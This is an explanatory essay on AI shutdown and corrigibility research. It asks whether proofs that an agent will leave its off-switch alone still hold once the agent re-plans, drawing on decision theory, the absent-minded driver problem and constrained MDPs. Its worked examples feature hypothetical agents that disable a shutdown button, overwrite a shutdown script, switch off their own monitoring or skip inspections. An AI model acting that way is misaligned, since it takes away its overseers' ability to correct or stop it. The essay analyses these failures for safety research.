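# Whether guarantees about an AI agent's policy survive when the agent re-plans mid-episode

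## Policies, plans and three ways of re-planning

An AI agent is a program that works through a task by taking one action after another and observing the results. Researchers who want people to be able to switch such an agent off have often tried to prove that it will not interfere. Many of these proofs show that the best plan, given what the agent believes and values at the outset, leaves the off-switch alone. But agents learn as they work, and some plan again when they do. For those agents, a proof about the first plan is useful only if the later plans also leave the off-switch alone.

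Suppose an agent has a week to sort an archive. It values a sorted archive at 100 and an unsorted one at 0. Its engineers may press a shutdown button on Friday, before the work is done, and on Monday the agent gives that a probability of 2 per cent. The agent could disable the button, but doing so would reduce the value of the outcome by 5. Leaving the button alone all week is worth 98 on average and disabling it on Monday is worth 95, so an engineer who compares those two numbers certifies that the agent will not interfere. On Wednesday the agent finds a memo about cancelling the project. Such a memo would turn up in 80 per cent of the weeks in which the engineers are going to press the button and in 1 per cent of the other weeks, so the agent now puts the chance of a press at 62 per cent. It plans again and disables the button, because disabling it is still worth 95 and leaving it alone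 is now worth only 38 on average.

To say what went wrong here takes a few definitions. An *episode* is one run of an agent, from its start to its end or its shutdown. A *history* is everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every possible history. That makes it more than a timetable, because it has one entry for the week in which the memo turns up and another for the week in which it doesn't. The *expected utility* of a policy π is the average value of the complete histories it might lead to, each weighted by its probability:

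EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) · u(h)

where h runs over complete histories and u(h) is the value the agent puts on h. *Updating* means replacing the old probabilities with probabilities conditional on what the agent has just observed. For the memo, that gives (0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98), or about 0.62.

With policies defined this way, the engineer's mistake was to overlook a third policy available on Monday, which was to wait and disable the button only if a memo like that appeared. That policy is worth about 99.5, more than either of the two the engineer considered. The agent was therefore still following its Monday plan on Wednesday, because the plan already included disabling the button, under an entry nobody had read. Re-planning did no damage in this case, and much of the subject is about distinguishing such cases from those in which it does.

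### The shutdown problem

The archive is a small instance of a general engineering task that Nate Soares and colleagues posed in 2015. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, divides the task into three requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise do its work competently. Without the third requirement the task would be trivial, because a program that does nothing never resists shutdown. The task is also easy for a system like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which, as Thornley notes, does not know that people could shut it down and could not stop them if it did. It becomes difficult when agents know about the button and can influence whether it is pressed or whether it works.

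The ban on *causing* a press is the least obvious of the demands. Thornley includes it because an agent that gets its own button pressed has challenged human control, just as one that blocks the button has. Thorstad (2026) drops the ban in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. Thorstad also refers to shutdown requests instead of a button, and limits the task to stated circumstances. Soares and colleagues had wanted a broader goal, a *corrigible* agent, which has no motive to resist, avoid or manipulate correction or shutdown by the people in charge. They also wanted it to repair safety measures that break and to preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as the system evolves.

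*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent maximising the discounted sum of a single reward function cannot meet all five of the paper's corrigibility criteria across a certain class of environments. In these environments the agent has, among other things, a shutdown action worth nothing and an action that replaces its own reward with a larger one. Designers therefore have to add structure beyond the reward, and they need a guarantee that this structure works.

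### Guarantees about the policy and guarantees about each step

A *policy-level guarantee* is a proven property of the policy an agent chooses at the start of an episode, evaluated from that point. A *step-level guarantee* is a property that holds for the agent's choice at every history it can reach, regardless of its earlier plans.

The Monday-best policy in the archive example meets a policy-level guarantee but breaks the corresponding step-level one, even without re-planning. The memo turns up in about 2.6 per cent of weeks, and the agent disables the button in exactly those weeks. Judged on Monday, the chance of interference is therefore below 3 per cent, which an engineer might reasonably accept, but once the agent has the memo, the chance is 1.

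The implication does run the other way. If the agent leaves the button alone at every history it can reach, then it leaves it alone on its first move, and again on its second whatever it has observed in between, and so on to the end. No complete history contains any interference, and the probability of interference as judged from the start is zero. A step-level guarantee about conduct is therefore the stronger of the two. (An agent might still have an entry for sabotage in its first plan and drop it before the time came. The plan on paper would then be worse than the conduct, but it is the conduct that people have to live with.)

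Published definitions of safe shutdown fall on both sides of this distinction. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) model shutdown as a sequence in which the agent chooses an action, the human says whether to shut down, and the agent chooses whether to obey. They call a policy beneficial if the human's expected utility under it is at least zero. In one of their examples, a policy of not manipulating the human and then obeying has an expected utility of 1/2. Because expected utility is an average, a policy can count as beneficial even if it occasionally causes a large loss. For example, a policy that yields 1/2 in 99 episodes out of 100 and a loss of 20 in the remaining one, where the agent disobeys, still has an expected utility of about 0.3.

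*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a property that is weak in another respect. Under its definition, an agent counts as not resisting shutdown if it eventually reaches the shutdown state, even if it first resists for a while or puts improper pressure on the decision. The paper acknowledges this and notes that a stricter condition from Carey and Everitt, *shutdown instructability*, rules out such behavior. The difference matters a good deal to an engineer trying to shut the agent down, because the agent may do a lot before it complies.

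Economists who design rules for other people's behaviour sometimes require more than either. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), which studies how a regulator that cannot bind itself should control the pace of a technology, calls a scheme time-consistent only if no better continuation exists after *any* history of decisions, including histories the scheme would never produce. This stronger requirement matters for agents too, because an agent that can re-plan may end up, through error or surprise, somewhere its first plan would not have led, and a property checked only along the planned route may not hold there.

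### Naive, resolute and sophisticated agents

A policy-level guarantee can also fall short because the agent stops following the policy, even if the policy is faultless at every history. Economists studied this problem long before anyone worried about shutting down AI agents.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who picks the best plan for spending a fixed stock of goods over time and is free to reconsider later. He concluded that the person generally won't stick to the plan, even if nothing unexpected happens, because they weight future satisfactions by their distance from the present, and that distance shrinks as time passes. A person who doesn't foresee this keeps making plans and dropping them; Strotz called such people spendthrifts. A person who does foresee it can remove or penalise the later options, which Strotz called precommitment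 and others call using a *commitment device*. Failing that, they can choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out.

In 1976 Hammond extended the analysis beyond consumer theory and gave the name *sophisticated* to choosing the best plan one will actually follow, as Lotito recounts in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. The philosopher Edward McClennen added the third type, *resolute* choice. In *Connections*, a chapter of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he credits Strotz with the contrast between myopic and sophisticated choice and presents resolute choice as a workable answer for agents whose evaluation of risky options departs from expected utility. Whether it makes sense to carry out a plan one would now reject has long been disputed.

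In AI terms, a *naive* agent picks the plan that looks best now, without foreseeing that it may later drop that plan. A *resolute* agent carries out its first plan even when it would later rank another continuation higher. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own later choices and picks the best action given them. All three may have the same beliefs and rewards, but they differ in which plans they treat as available.

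Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a gym example to distinguish them. The agent can buy a membership, which costs 1, or go home, which is worth 0 and ends the episode. If it buys, it can exercise, which costs 16, or go home. If it exercises, it then gets a benefit of 30. Nothing in the problem is random. The agent weights a reward t steps ahead by 1/(1+t), so the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3. This is a form of *hyperbolic discounting*, which behavioural scientists have found describes people fairly well.

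Seen from the start, the full plan of buying, exercising and enjoying is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1.

Buying and then going home is worth −1, and going home at once is worth 0. So the full plan is the best of the three. Now let the agent buy the membership and look again. Exercise is no longer one step away but immediate, and the benefit is one step away instead of two:

−16 + 30/2 = −1.

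Going home is still worth 0, so it has become the better choice. The choice changes because the relative weights change. Viewed from the start, the benefit counts for two thirds as much per unit as the exercise (1/3 against 1/2), and two thirds of 30 is 20, which is more than 16. After the purchase, it counts for only half as much, and half of 30 is 15, which is less than 16. The agent has learned nothing in between, and the rewards are the same.

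| Agent | At the start | After buying | Worth, judged from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Buys | Goes home | −1 |
| Resolute | Buys | Exercises | 1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home | Would go home | 0 |

The naive agent buys because it expects to follow the full plan, but then leaves without exercising, which is the worst of the three results by its original ranking. The resolute agent gets the best result by buying and exercising, even though it would prefer going home if it ranked its options again. The sophisticated agent works backwards. It sees that it would not exercise and would therefore be paying 1 for nothing, so it never buys. Skalse and Abate prove that all three would behave the same way if they discounted exponentially, with each further step of delay cutting the weight by the same factor.

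The example becomes one about safety if an inspection replaces the exercise. Starting a job gives a reward of −1, stopping for inspection gives −16, and passing it gives +30 one step later. An engineer correctly proves that the best policy, judged from the start, is to start the job and stop for the inspection. A resolute agent will follow that policy. A naive agent will start the job intending to stop for the inspection, then skip it. A sophisticated agent will decline the job. These last two agents don't follow the policy in the proof because *dynamic consistency* fails. This is the condition that the plan that is best at the start is still best at each later point it reaches.

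A proof's premises sometimes show which type of agent it assumes. Thornley's first theorem about shutdown assumes a sophisticated agent, because its Backward Induction condition requires the agent to predict what it would choose at the next step after each of its present options and to use those predictions to value the options. Resolute agents need some memory. Skalse and Abate show that in some problems no resolute policy can depend on the current state alone, because the right action also depends on how long the episode has been running, whereas naive and sophisticated agents never need more than the current state. A resolute agent that loses track of when it started may therefore be unable to keep to its plan, even if its designers built it to.

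Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, ran an experiment that recorded both their subjects' decisions and how the subjects valued the problems they faced. Most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few behaved like the sophisticated agent of theory. This is not evidence about software, but it is a reason not to assume that intelligence brings foresight about one's own later choices.

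### What can change in the middle of an episode

The archive agent and the gym agent both did something at the midpoint that an engineer might not have expected on the first day, but they did it for different reasons. Strotz observed that a man may abandon yesterday's plan even if neither his tastes nor his knowledge of the future has changed unexpectedly, because his discount function is now "the old one shifted forward in time". There are therefore three possible sources of change to distinguish: the agent's beliefs, its objective, and a rule of choice that refers to "now".

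An agent may re-plan because its beliefs have changed. The archive agent changed only its probabilities and valued a sorted archive at 100 throughout. Its best policy on Monday already included disabling the button on Wednesday if it found the memo, so it had in effect endorsed that action in advance. Lotito's account of dynamic consistency accordingly sets aside changes of plan that come from new information, since a plan with branches already provides for them. But an agent may discover a possibility that it had never represented, and its policy then has no entry for the history it is in. *Decision Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a proposal by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø that in such cases the agent should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities it already knew. Philosophers dispute this rule, and even if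 it is right, it only repairs the agent's beliefs. The agent still has to make a new plan, which no proof about the old policy covers.

Hammond's example of a changing objective, as Lotito retells it, is a person deciding whether to try an addictive drug. Their first choice is to take it for a while and then stop, their second is never to start, and their last is to become an addict. Once they have started, addiction makes them prefer continuing to stopping. A naive person ends up addicted, and a sophisticated one never starts. Lotito adds that a resolute person starts and then stops. The Stanford entry gives less support to resolute choice in such cases. It discusses Ulysses, whose wishes the sirens' song will transform, and argues that resolute choice does not differ from sophisticated choice when wishes change in this way, so he should have himself tied to the mast.

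For an artificial agent, the counterpart of addiction is any event that changes its goal, such as retraining in the middle of a task. New instructions are a borderline case. If the agent's goal was always to do whatever its user currently asks, a new instruction changes only its beliefs. If the instruction replaces the goal, the old policy was best for a goal the agent no longer has.

*A rule that refers to "now".* In the gym example, only the point from which the agent counted delay changed, while the facts and rewards stayed the same. Strotz uses champagne on September 26 to illustrate the difference between weighting a date and weighting its distance from now. Any extra weight the date carries because it is his birthday stays the same as the day approaches, but a weight that depends on how far off the day is changes daily.

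Discounting is just one rule of this sort. Another lets an agent adopt any plan whose chance of causing harm, from that point on, is at most 1 per cent. If the agent plans once, the limit for the episode is 1 per cent. If it plans ten times, and each time runs the full 1 per cent risk before planning again, the chance of harm somewhere in the episode is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, even though it never breaks the rule. A moving baseline has the same effect. Suppose an agent must not push the chance of its own shutdown more than one percentage point below what it was at the moment of planning. Over ten rounds of planning, it can lower that chance from 20 per cent to 10 per cent.

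One way to classify a doubtful case is to describe the later history to the agent as it was at the start of the episode and ask what it would want done there. If only its beliefs have changed since, the earlier agent gives the same answer as the later one. In the gym example the earlier agent says "exercise", and in the drug example it says "stop", but the later agent prefers otherwise in both. These two cases can be told apart by checking whether the value of the outcomes has changed or only their distance in time. If only the distance has changed, an engineer can fix the drifting baseline by writing the starting date into the rule, but this doesn't help when the agent has come to want something else.

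## When re-planning leaves a guarantee intact

When the archive agent disabled its button on Wednesday, it did what its best Monday policy prescribed for a week with a memo. This agreement follows from a general result. If four conditions hold, every continuation of an optimal policy is still optimal at each history the policy can reach, so an agent that re-plans will find nothing better. The agent must value complete histories the same way throughout the episode, update its beliefs by conditioning, and remember everything it has observed and done. The world must respond only to the agent's actions, not to the policy behind them.

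### Swapping in a better continuation

Let π be a policy that is optimal from the start, and let m be some history that π reaches partway through the episode with positive probability. The complete histories that π might lead to divide into those that pass through m and those that don't, so its expected utility splits in two:

EU(π) = A + P(m) · EU(π | m)

Here A is the contribution of the complete histories that don't pass through m, and EU(π | m) is the average value of those that do, with probabilities conditional on m. If the agent reached m and found a continuation with a higher average value than the one in π, we could build a new policy that uses the better continuation from m onwards and copies π everywhere else. The two policies would differ only from m onwards, so P(m) and A would be the same for both. The new policy would therefore be worth more than π from the start, by P(m) times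 the improvement at m. But π was optimal from the start, so no such continuation exists.

The archive figures fit this. Switching to sabotage in a week with a memo gains 57 (95 instead of 38), and such weeks occur with probability 0.0258. The expected gain is therefore about 1.5, which is the difference between the best Monday policy (99.5) and leaving the button alone (98).

Each condition supports one step of the argument. The improvement at m counts as an improvement from the start only because the agent scores complete histories with the same u at both times. That score may depend on the past, so an agent can care on Friday about having misled someone on Monday, as long as its Monday plan gave the matter the same weight. Conditioning makes the probabilities agree, since the original probability of a complete history through m is P(m) times its probability given m. Memory ensures that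 the new entry applies only at m. If something in the world reads the policy in advance and acts on it, a new entry for m may change the chance of reaching m, a problem that a later section discusses.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe it as well known that, for an agent with perfect memory, a policy is optimal if and only if no other continuation beats it at any point it reaches. They prove that this also holds for an agent that forgets its own earlier moves, provided it forgets nothing that bears on chance events and never passes twice through points it can't tell apart.

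An agent that re-plans one action at a time can end up with a worse plan if it forgets its own moves. With perfect memory, an agent that can't gain by changing any single action can't gain by changing the whole plan either. But an agent that has forgotten its first move can get stuck with two actions that are each best given the other, even though a different pair would be better.

### Objectives that keep their ranking

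Whether an agent that adds up discounted rewards keeps u fixed depends on how it discounts. Skalse and Abate give the exact condition, which goes back to Strotz. The ranking of every pair of reward streams stays the same as time passes if and only if the weight on a reward t steps away is proportional to γᵗ, for some γ between 0 and 1. With these weights, every remaining weight has grown by the same factor after n steps, so the ranking doesn't change.

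The gym example has a different result under this rule. At the start, the agent values exercising and then enjoying the benefit at −16γ + 30γ², which is γ(30γ − 16). After the purchase, it values them at 30γ − 16. The two values always have the same sign, so the agent wants to exercise both before and after the purchase if γ is above 8/15, and at neither time if γ is below 8/15.

An agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead fails the condition, because it gives full weight to rewards inside its window and none to later ones. Say the window covers the present step and the next two. At step 2 the agent can stop for an inspection, which gives a reward of 1, or skip it, which gives nothing at once and 10 at step 4. At step 0 the agent can't see step 4, so it plans to stop. At step 2 the reward of 10 is within its window, so it skips the inspection. Certifying the plan made at step 0 would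 therefore not guarantee that the agent stops.

A discount rate can still vary if it depends on something other than distance from the present. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derives discounting from an agent's preferences over *prospects*, each consisting of a state and a policy to follow from there. Pitis assumes that these preferences don't depend on the time or on how the agent reached the state, and adds seven axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory: asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth makes the agent indifferent between policies that produce identical behaviour. The sixth is dynamic consistency. If the agent prefers taking action a and then following policy Π to taking a and then following policy Ω, it still prefers Π to Ω after taking a but before seeing the resulting state, and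 the converse also holds. The seventh is that the value of following Π for n steps and Ω afterwards approaches the value of following Π throughout as n grows.

From the first six Pitis derives a version of the *Bellman equation*, the formula that most reinforcement learning uses to break a long problem into single steps:

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

The value of taking action a in state s and then following Π is an immediate reward R plus a discount Γ times the expected value of what follows. This follows because the agent ranks continuations by expected utility both before and after taking a, and dynamic consistency makes the two rankings identical. Two expected-utility scales for the same ranking can differ only by a positive multiplier, which here is Γ, and an added constant, which is R.

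Because Γ is always positive, it never reverses the ranking of two continuations. It may vary between states and actions, and may sometimes exceed 1, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. This is compatible with the result about γᵗ because Skalse and Abate consider weights that depend only on how far off a reward is, whereas Γ depends on the state and action and stays the same no matter when the agent evaluates them.

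Pitis also proves that if any optimal policy exists, one exists that depends only on the current state, so an agent of this kind can delete its old plan without losing anything. If the agent's preferences depend on the past, a designer can satisfy the assumption about history by including the relevant parts of the past in the current state, although the number of states may then become infinite.

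Many engineers prefer a fixed discount rate, and Pitis shows that for any fixed γ below 1, some reward function keeps the best policy optimal and gives it the same value. But in an example with three paths along a cliff, every fixed rate that fits the agent's best plans reverses the agent's ranking of two of the paths. A guarantee about the optimal policy therefore carries over to the fixed-rate model, but a guarantee about which of two inferior plans the agent would choose may not.

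### Ignoring what might have happened

Pitis assumes the independence axiom, under which an agent that prefers one gamble to another still prefers it when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third gamble. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived this axiom from requirements on behaviour in decision trees. The agent must treat what remains of a tree as if it were the whole problem, so that its choice depends only on what can still happen, which is a form of *separability*. The consequences it chooses also mustn't depend on how the tree is laid out, so choosing a whole plan at the start must lead to the same consequences as choosing step by step. Hammond proved that such behaviour follows an ordering that satisfies independence. If the behaviour is also continuous, the agent must be maximising expected utility.

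A pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais made famous in 1953 shows why an agent might change its plan mid-episode. In both versions, the episode ends early with probability 0.89. Otherwise the agent chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. In the first version, the early ending also pays $1 million. Judged from the start, the safe option guarantees $1 million, while the gamble carries a 1 per cent chance of nothing, and many people prefer the safe option. In the second version, the early ending pays nothing. The safe option then gives an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and the gamble a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and many of the same people prefer the gamble.

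When the agent comes to choose, the same things can still happen in both versions. A separable agent therefore makes the same choice in both, and if its plans were the popular ones, it breaks one of them. An expected-utility maximiser never gets into this position, because the early ending adds the same amount to the value of both options and so can't affect which is better.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) defends agents with the popular preferences by giving up separability. Machina's agent keeps its original ranking, which takes into account the risks it has already run. It therefore follows its original plan in both cases, taking the safe million if the early ending would have paid a million and gambling if the early ending would have paid nothing.

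Machina's proposal preserves policy-level guarantees for agents that don't maximise expected utility, but it makes those agents harder to check. Their choices depend on losses and gains that were possible earlier but didn't happen, so an engineer who inspects only the agent's present situation can't predict what it will do. If the agent restarts from a saved state that leaves out those earlier risks, it may drop the plan. If a designer wants an agent to keep its plans and to choose based only on what lies ahead, the agent must maximise expected utility.

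### Ties, and entries that nobody tested

The swap argument rules out a better continuation at m, but others may be equally good. Suppose two ways of finishing the archive are both worth 100, and one of them overwrites the script that runs the shutdown button. The agent's first plan takes the harmless route because its search found that route first. When the agent re-plans on Wednesday, its search runs in a different order and it takes the other route. All of the theorem's conditions still hold, and the new plan is worth as much to the agent as the old one.

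So it matters whether an engineer has proved that *some* optimal policy leaves the button alone or that *every* optimal policy does. Skalse and Abate prove that the sets of resolute, naive and sophisticated policies are the same under exponential discounting, but an agent may choose a different policy from that set when it re-plans. They give the extreme example of a reward that is zero everywhere, for which every policy is resolute, naive and sophisticated.

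A property that every optimal policy has survives any number of re-plannings. Replacing a continuation with an equally good one leaves expected utility unchanged, so the spliced policy is also optimal and has the property. For a property that only some optimal policies have, the designer can store the rule that broke the tie, or penalize interference to remove the tie. The penalty needs to be larger than the planner's errors in estimating value, or the agent will still treat the routes with and without interference as equally good.

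Planning errors can also grow mid-episode, which the theorem doesn't show. A plan that is within 0.1 of the best possible when judged on Monday can fall short by as much as 0.1/P(m) once the agent is at m. For the archive memo, that is almost 4 points. The rarer the history, the less near-optimality limits what the agent might do there. When P(m) is zero, even an optimal policy can contain any instruction for m, because a bad one doesn't lower the policy's expected score from the start. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore test a policy only at points it reaches with positive probability.

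An agent can end up at such a point in two ways. It may slip and take an action that its policy never takes. Its beliefs about the world are then still usable, and re-planning may well improve on the action that the policy specifies there, which was chosen without care. Or the agent may observe something it had ruled out, such as an engineer in a building it was certain was empty. Conditioning on that observation would mean dividing zero by zero, so the update rule is undefined, and what the agent does next depends on parts of its design that the theorem doesn't cover. Skalse and Abate avoid the first difficulty by defining an optimal policy as one that is best from every state, including states it would never enter. A designer can avoid the second by having the agent give every possible observation at least a small probability, although this only works for observations that somebody thought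 to include.

### An agent that cannot tell where it is

Perfect memory is the condition real agents are least likely to meet, because storing everything takes a lot of space. Piccione and Rubinstein devised an example of a driver whose only defect is a failure of memory. To get home, which is worth 4, the driver has to pass one motorway exit and leave at the next. Leaving at the first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The two exits look alike, and on reaching one, the driver can't remember whether they have already passed the other.

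Any plan therefore has one entry for both exits. If the driver continues with probability p each time, the chance of ending at the motel is p² and the chance of getting home is p(1 − p). The plan is worth

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Now the driver reaches an exit and thinks again. Someone following this plan gets to the second exit on two thirds of trips and to the first on all of them, so the matching belief is that this is the first exit with probability 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6. From the first exit, continuing with probability p is worth 4p − 3p², as before. From the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p. The driver now wants to maximise

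0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p)

and the best p is 1/3. By this calculation, changing the plan raises the expected value from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every exit averages 1, less than the 4/3 of the original plan. The driver has learned nothing unexpected, since reaching an exit was certain, and still wants the same things.

The swap argument fails here because the entry at m applies at both exits, so changing it also changes what happens at the exit the driver may already have passed. The belief of 0.6 also assumes that the driver continues with probability 2/3. For a driver who has switched to 1/3, the matching belief is 0.75. Optimising again with that belief gives 1/2, and the next round gives 5/12. Further rounds converge to 4/9, the only plan that this way of re-planning leaves unchanged. Its average payoff is about 1.19, so a driver who re-plans until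 the plan stops changing still does worse than one who never re-plans.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one exit controls only what happens at that exit. The driver should assume the planned 2/3 probability of continuing at the other exit, because the same reasoning will take place there. Leaving now is then worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, where the 2 is the value of arriving at the second exit and continuing there with probability 2/3. Since the two values are equal, the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

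The driver also has no reason to keep to the plan, because leaving and continuing have the same expected payoff. The plan survives only if the driver goes on randomising in the planned proportions. A driver who always leaves instead gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. So even in the reassuring analysis, a forgetful agent's guarantee depends on how it breaks ties.

Piccione and Rubinstein had considered the same analysis in their original paper and thought it reasonable but not compulsory. In a reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they imagine a driver who consults a program at each exit and can then replace it with another that will also apply at any later exit. If the program continues with probability 2/3 and the driver believes he has used it at every exit so far, switching to one that continues with probability 1/3 again appears to raise his expected payoff from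 1.6 to 1.8. They ask why the driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when the same circumstances are about to recur.

For software, part of this dispute depends on how the agent works. Aumann, Hart and Perry have described the agent's powers correctly if re-planning selects one action and leaves the stored policy alone, but if re-planning overwrites the stored policy, the change also affects later exits. In either case, an agent that runs the same procedure at both exits is safer computing the best rule as judged from the start and using it each time. That rule is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an average payoff of 4/3.

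Theorists still disagree. Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, argue that the driver does learn at an exit that the trip hasn't already ended in the disastrous area. In one of their models, updating on this gives a probability of continuing of about 0.53. They regard the change from 2/3 as an ordinary response to evidence, although a driver who always used 0.53 would average a payoff of about 1.28.

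An agent's beliefs can change without new information even when it does not control the car. In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry describe a passenger in a car that leaves the road at each of two indistinguishable exits with probability 1/2. The passenger gives the car a 1/4 chance of reaching the end of the road at the start, and a 1/3 chance at an exit. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the end is therefore a bad buy at the start and a good one at an exit, and the passenger is right both times. Buying at every exit makes $5 per trip on average, because the passenger holds two tickets on the trips that win. Certifying that an agent would refuse an offer at the start of an episode therefore does not establish that it would refuse the same offer later, even if it has learned nothing in between.

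All of this assumes that the driver can't tell which exit he is at, whether it is the first or the second. An agent with an incomplete log might recognise the first exit and be unsure only at the second. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* studies variants in which the points an agent can't tell apart don't form separate groups. In one of them, the plan that is best at the start fails even the test that Aumann, Hart and Perry proposed. Board also finds that an agent with more information can do worse than one with less, so adding to an agent's memory without making it complete may not make the guarantee more likely to hold.

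## Guarantees stated as averages over an episode

Engineers often state a safety requirement as a limit in addition to the agent's objective. For example, the agent may maximize its reward provided that the probability of harm over the whole episode stays below 5 per cent, or that the expected cost stays below some figure. The argument that an optimal plan remains optimal at every history it reaches applies to the objective but not to this kind of limit. The limit applies to an average over all possible histories, so all the violations it permits can occur in one rare history, as the archive agent's did in the weeks with a memo.

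Suppose an agent runs a long computing job and must keep the chance that it ever switches off its own monitoring to at most 5 per cent. The disk fills up in 5 per cent of episodes, and the agent's policy is to switch off the monitoring only in those episodes, to free space. This policy meets the cap exactly, but a violation is certain once the disk has filled.

The total probability of harm is a weighted sum over the histories m that the agent might have at a given time:

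P(harm) = Σ P(m) · P(harm | m)

If the total probability of harm is at most c, the only guarantee for a single history m is that P(harm | m) is at most c/P(m). With a 5 per cent cap, the risk after a history that occurs in 20 per cent of episodes can be as high as 25 per cent, and the risk after one that occurs in 5 per cent or fewer can be as high as 100 per cent. The cap does limit how often the agent reaches high-risk histories. At most one episode in ten can reach a history where the remaining risk is 50 per cent or more, because otherwise those episodes alone would push the total above 5 per cent.

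Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, prove the same thing for automatic controllers that limit the probability of a system leaving its safe region at any time during a mission. Meeting this limit guarantees nothing about the rest of the mission from a particular later state, because bad luck may have brought the system somewhere dangerous. The limit still holds on average over the states the system might have reached, if missions that have already failed are counted as having zero probability of staying safe.

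Expected costs also average over steps. As *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) points out, a limit on a sum lets low terms compensate for high ones, so it doesn't keep every state within bounds. *Safety by Design* (2026), which studies repeated choices among actions with uncertain costs, instead requires the realised cost to stay below a threshold with high probability. That stops a policy from offsetting one large loss against many small savings. But if a designer applied the same rule to whole episodes, the failures it tolerates could still all occur in one history.

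### When re-planning renews the cap

The disk agent's violation was already in the certified plan. Re-planning can also add violations that were not in any plan, if the agent applies the full cap to each new plan. In the earlier example, a 1 per cent limit on each plan allowed a total risk of about 9.6 per cent over ten plans, and 69 plans would take the total above 50 per cent.

The standard model for limits of this kind is the *constrained Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. The constrained version adds a cost, and the task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a limit. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) shows that the only optimal policy for such a problem may violate Bellman's principle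 of optimality, which requires an optimal policy to remain optimal from every state it reaches.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) work through Haviv's example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. The system starts with a coin toss. On heads it enters region 1, where it earns nothing and spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states. On tails it reaches state y, where the agent chooses between actions a and b. Action a leads to region 2, which pays $10 a step and has very few bad states. Action b leads to region 3, which pays $20 a step and where the system spends 10 per cent of its time in bad states. Once the system enters a region, it never leaves. The limit on the expected share of time in bad states is 12.5 per cent.

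Judged from the start, a policy that chooses b has an expected share of

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15

which breaks the limit, so the optimal policy chooses a. But an agent that has reached y and solves the same problem from there finds that b gives a share of only 10 per cent, which is within the limit, and pays twice as much. It switches to b, and the share judged from the start rises to 15 per cent.

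The switch increases the expected reward measured from the start, as the swap argument predicts, but the resulting policy is outside the permitted set. Whether b is acceptable depends on region 1, even though an agent at y has already avoided that region. Chong and colleagues relate this to Alexander Shapiro's definition of time consistency, under which decisions shouldn't depend on scenarios that the agent knows can no longer happen. This is separability again, and as in the Allais case, an agent that insists on it abandons its plan, in this case by breaking the cap.

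### The worst tenth of outcomes

Designers worried about rare disasters may prefer to control the worst outcomes. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, at the 10 per cent level is the average loss over the worst tenth of outcomes. However, an agent that recalculates CVaR mid-episode may drop a precaution it had planned to take.

Suppose the network has an 8 per cent chance of failing during a job, and a failure costs 60 whatever the agent does. If the network holds, the agent can stop for an inspection, which costs 10, or skip it and face a 1 per cent chance of a fault that costs 50.

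| | CVaR judged from the start | CVaR once the network has held |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 50 | 10 |
| Skip | 52.6 | 5 |

At the start, the worst tenth of outcomes consists of the 8 percentage points in which the network fails and the worst 2 of the other 92. With the inspection, the average loss in that tenth is (8 × 60 + 2 × 10)/10, or 50. Without it, faults account for 0.92 of the last 2 points, and the average is (8 × 60 + 0.92 × 50)/10, or 52.6. The agent therefore plans to inspect. Once the network has held, the agent considers the worst tenth of the remaining outcomes. Without the inspection, 1 point of that tenth has a loss of 50 and the other 9 have none, so the average is 5. With the inspection, the average is 10, so the agent skips it.

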